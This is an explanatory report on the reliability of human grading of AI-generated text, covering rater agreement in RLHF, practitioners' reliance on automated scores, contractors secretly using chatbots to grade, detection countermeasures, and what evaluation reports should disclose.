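Yang and colleagues' review didn't record how many studies trained their raters, gave them written guidance or measured agreement, so it can't show how common these practices are. Five studies listed problems such as insufficient training, or difficulty telling neighboring grades apart, among their limitations. Another five didn't define the properties their raters graded. Studies also used the word "usefulness" differently, so Yang and colleagues had to classify it as relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study.

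In the review's tables, 20 public health studies graded whether text was easy to understand, and 14 of them used only clinicians as raters. Five used mixed panels, which could include patients but could also pair clinicians with researchers or students. Most of these studies therefore measured whether clinicians thought patients would understand the text, a prediction that patients could have tested by reading it.

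### Audits of language research

Published descriptions of human grading are often incomplete, and most of the papers that Ruan and colleagues checked left out the raters' instructions.

Descriptions can also be hard to interpret. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how papers from 2018 to 2025 reported their use of human raters. To check the coding, two people independently classified 71 cases. Their classifications matched 93% of the time for the level of agreement reported, 83% for training, but only 66% for how the raters had been recruited. The coding categories may explain some of the disagreement about recruitment, but the papers probably didn't describe it clearly either.

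*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) audits human evaluation of long machine-written texts. Its coders gave a paper credit for reporting any information about a topic, without asking whether the information was sufficient. This rule can overstate how many papers report enough to assess the grades. The coders reached 73% agreement after several rounds of feedback, and then each coded a separate batch of papers. Most papers therefore had only one coder, which makes the coding hard to check, just as a grade from a single rater is.

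### Agreement in training from human feedback

Companies also use human grades to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually compare two outputs, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, so errors in the grades can change how the chatbot behaves.

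Jafari and colleagues, who studied the three psychiatrists, write that a review of major RLHF papers found agreement statistics missing from most methodology sections. The review they cite, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), doesn't count how many papers report agreement, so it doesn't show that most omit it, though that may be true. It cites three major papers that do report agreement, with rates from 63% to 77%.

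These agreement rates are modest. If raters choose between two outputs and pick each about equally often, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, and 77% to about 0.54. Some of the rates compare raters with researchers rather than with one another. Casper and colleagues also note that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgments. This probably raised agreement, so raters chosen without that test might agree less.

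Individual raters may not agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in public datasets, and counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. The typical rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of the differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical. Any team can run this check on its own data by including a few near-duplicate items, and it may reveal carelessness that comparing raters with one another would miss.

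Outsiders usually can't run such checks on commercial data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that nobody outside the companies can measure whether the instructions given to raters produce the intended model behavior, because the companies keep this work private.

### Practitioners who rely on automated scores

Some teams rarely use human raters. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they evaluate explanations. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were doctoral students and two were professors. Three hadn't graded explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as evaluating translations or summaries.

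All nine said that automated scores were becoming a popular way to measure quality. The five company scientists said they almost always default to these scores for free text, because they work quickly and can rarely collect human grades except for long-term research. The academics were more open to human grading. One professor has people grade a small subset and compares their grades with the automated scores.

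The practitioners found the scores hard to interpret, and one wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at them. Visual Fidelity, which Hossain and colleagues use to score explanations of answers about images, shows why such scores can be hard to interpret. It turns each claim about the image into a question, has another model answer the questions by looking at the image, and reports the share of "yes" answers. If that model misreads the image, a sound explanation gets a low score. An explanation can also get a perfect score while ignoring the detail that decides the answer, as long as everything it mentions is in the image.

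People therefore check some explanations by hand. One participant said, "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory." Teams can use the scores to decide which examples to read, for instance by starting with the lowest. This finds sound explanations with unfairly low scores but misses bad explanations with high scores, so the sample should also include some high-scoring explanations. Another participant trusts a score if it matches their own judgment. This tests the score against only one rater, with no way to tell whether that rater is reliable.

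Hossain and colleagues then built a tool with charts and filters for exploring the scores. In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners flagged more potential problems using the tool than using a spreadsheet-style list, though this doesn't necessarily mean they correctly identified more problems. The interviews show how some teams work, but nine people are far too few to establish how common any practice is.

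### Raters who use AI

People paid to grade AI output may use AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, reports on contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, including by rating and criticizing ChatGPT's replies. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

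Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Neither statement gives a rate, so the article shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay raters per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners. The contractor who admitted using AI also said they found no joy in the work.

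A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices lower agreement, so an agreement coefficient can help expose them. Copied AI judgments can instead raise agreement.

Suppose three raters decide whether explanations are sound or flawed, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Now suppose some of them instead secretly copy the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives each of them the same answer.

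| Raters who copy | Average agreement between pairs | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89.6% |
| One | 68% | 89.6% |
| Two | 79% | 80% |
| Three | 100% | 80% |

When two raters copy the chatbot's grade, they always form a majority, so its grade becomes the final one. Agreement rises by about 11 percentage points while accuracy falls by almost 10, so a manager who looked only at agreement would think the raters had improved.

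Raters who copy grades from chatbots could also agree more often, even if they use different chatbots. In *TaP* (2025), pairs of people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons between AI outputs, while pairs of language models agreed on more than 90%. The study used the models openly as raters, but secret copying would add the same extra agreement to grades that a team believes are human.

If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, copying would make the majority more accurate in this example. The grades would still be invalid for some purposes, such as finding out whether patients think an explanation is clear.

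### Countermeasures in a study of fiction

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from graduate writing programs and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short passages of literary prose by people and by AI, without telling them which was which. They also took several precautions against careless raters and AI use. The readers judged writing quality and style, but the same precautions could apply to grading explanations.

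As one precaution, the researchers required readers to justify each choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text. They flagged people whose reasons were generic, off topic or inconsistent with their choice. Requiring reasons makes random clicking harder, and Kutlu and colleagues' work on web pages suggests that it can also make judgments more accurate. But it adds writing to the task, the part a chatbot can do most easily.

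The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Each passage could be up to 450 words long, so a pair could contain 900 words, which would take more than three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Someone could skim a few lines, guess, and still pass. A rater who uses a chatbot could also pass by waiting before submitting.

**AI-text detection** was meant to catch people who had used AI to write their reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every reason through Pangram, a commercial detector, and excluded those people. In their own results, Pangram identified 97% of the AI passages that came from ordinary prompts, but only 3% of those from models the researchers had trained further on a particular author's books. Few raters would train a model to hide their use of AI. Length is a more practical concern, because the passages were much longer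 than a typical reason of two or three sentences, so the 97% may not apply to reasons.

A detector also can't catch a rater who asks a chatbot which passage is better and then explains the chatbot's choice in their own words, because the rater wrote the text.

By contrast, the internal document that Cox describes forbids reviewers to use detectors because "They are not reliable." Instead, reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They mustn't tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide their use of AI. This avoids relying on one piece of software, but reviewers can also make mistakes, and a rater who doesn't know the reason for an accusation will find it hard to answer.

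False accusations matter more when someone's job is at stake. Pangram didn't misclassify any human passages in the fiction study, but if the test covered all 150 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, checking 10,000 honest contractors once each would wrongly flag about 200 of them, and some of the projects Cox describes have more contractors than that.

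The college-educated readers agreed very little despite all the precautions, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.08 and 0.26. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to differences in taste. The low agreement is also weak evidence that most readers weren't copying the same chatbot, because that would have raised agreement.

A team can also check more directly by having several popular chatbots grade the same explanations. If one rater's grades match a chatbot's much more closely than other raters' do, including on explanations where the chatbot is clearly wrong, the team has good reason to investigate. A match on correct grades proves little, since a careful rater and a good model should both get those right.

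### What a report should state

Casper and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they selected and trained their raters, what type of feedback they collected, and how they checked quality and consistency. A report on graded explanations needs more detail. The table gives examples for an imaginary project in which teachers decide whether each of 1,000 arithmetic explanations is acceptable.

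| Topic | Example of a sufficient statement |
|---|---|
| Who rated | Twelve primary school teachers, each with at least three years' experience, paid by the hour |
| Screening | Thirty applicants graded 20 explanations with known flaws, and the 12 who caught at least 16 joined the project |
| Training | One two-hour calibration session on 30 explanations that aren't in the results |
| Overlap | Two raters for every explanation, and a third for those on which they disagreed |
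| Instructions | The full rubric, with its examples and the date of every change, and a description of what raters saw besides the explanation |
| Agreement before discussion | 80% of explanations, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.65), from the first two grades only |
| How splits were settled | The third rater graded 200 explanations without seeing the earlier grades, and the majority decided |
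| Use of AI | Forbidden by contract; one rater removed, and all of that person's grades replaced |

The row on splits needs precise wording because "we resolved disagreements" could describe many different procedures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* distinguishes between taking a majority vote, weighting votes by reliability, letting an expert decide, adding another rater, discussing until everyone agrees, and keeping the disagreement in the final labels. A report should also state how many items the team discarded because nobody could settle them.

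If the raters' contracts or patients' privacy prevent the team from publishing individual grades, it can still publish a table of how often each combination of grades occurred, so that readers can recalculate how closely the raters agreed.
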